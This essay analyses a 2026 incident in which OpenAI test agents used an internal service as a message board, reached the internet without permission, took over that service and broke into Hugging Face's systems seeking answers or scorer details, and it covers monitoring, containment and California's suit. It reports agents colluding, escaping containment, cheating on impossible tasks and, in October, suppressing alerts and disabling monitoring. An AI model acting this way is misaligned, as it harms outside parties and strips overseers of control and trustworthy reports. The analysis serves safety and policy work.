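OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. According to its technical report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an internal service as a message board, but the team on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of that service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing two days later, although the leaders of the response still didn't understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

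OpenAI therefore had much of the information it needed. A scenario in which agents in separate tests cooperate to escape would have given the staff on call a reason to treat the messages as an emergency. It could also have led the company to look for impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that could report a broken task and stop would have had less reason to cheat.

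That scenario is easy to write now. But the attack surprised even Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who had published a threat model about an AI system called Alex years earlier. She titled her comments, published on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI could not have prepared in detail for every story someone might invent, but it didn't need to predict the message board. It had already written that a model might bypass a sandbox, and could have asked where its most capable models were running with the fewest safeguards.

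### What general containment would have achieved

Better containment would have helped even if no one knew what the agents were looking for. If the test machines had had no usable route to outside systems, the agents could not have entered Hugging Face's systems to look for either answers or information about the scorer. Monitoring every test would also have given staff a chance to intervene. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

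That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company needs some reason to pay for it. The belief that a capable model might do something nobody asked for is reason enough, even without a forecast of catastrophe.

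But OpenAI already had containment, and it failed. The company had let agents use an internal service to install software, a compromise between security and usefulness that reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. Unless a company cuts every connection, it has to decide which ones are safe, which requires some idea of what the agents can do. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls, so that one unexpected weakness doesn't defeat them all. The controls must also be independent of the models. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

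Containing tests would do little about other pathways to harm. It can't stop a customer from misusing a released model, and many products would be useless without internet access.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The suit alleges that the company misled the public about its safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Boone reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

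Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how detailed a prediction has to be. Hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organize an attack to learn about a scorer. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that a model might bypass a sandbox, and weeks before the attack it had seen agents reach the internet. In American negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. This suit makes different claims, so that test may not apply directly, but if the court reasons similarly, a coarse threat model could be enough to create a duty to act. OpenAI's reply may even help Bonta, since it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every major company has identified it.

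The suit also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, outsiders trying to improve their own threat models had seen no more than about a third of the cases. Bonta wants the court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged violations, and penalize each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. The orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, which would total only $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, though the court could count violations differently.

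If California wins, prosecutors could use a company's published threat model as proof that it foresaw a danger, so its lawyers may advise it to publish less or to write more vaguely. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by requiring companies to give regulators detailed scenarios in confidence, and by treating a company that failed to consider an obvious danger at least as severely as one that described a danger but failed to prevent it.
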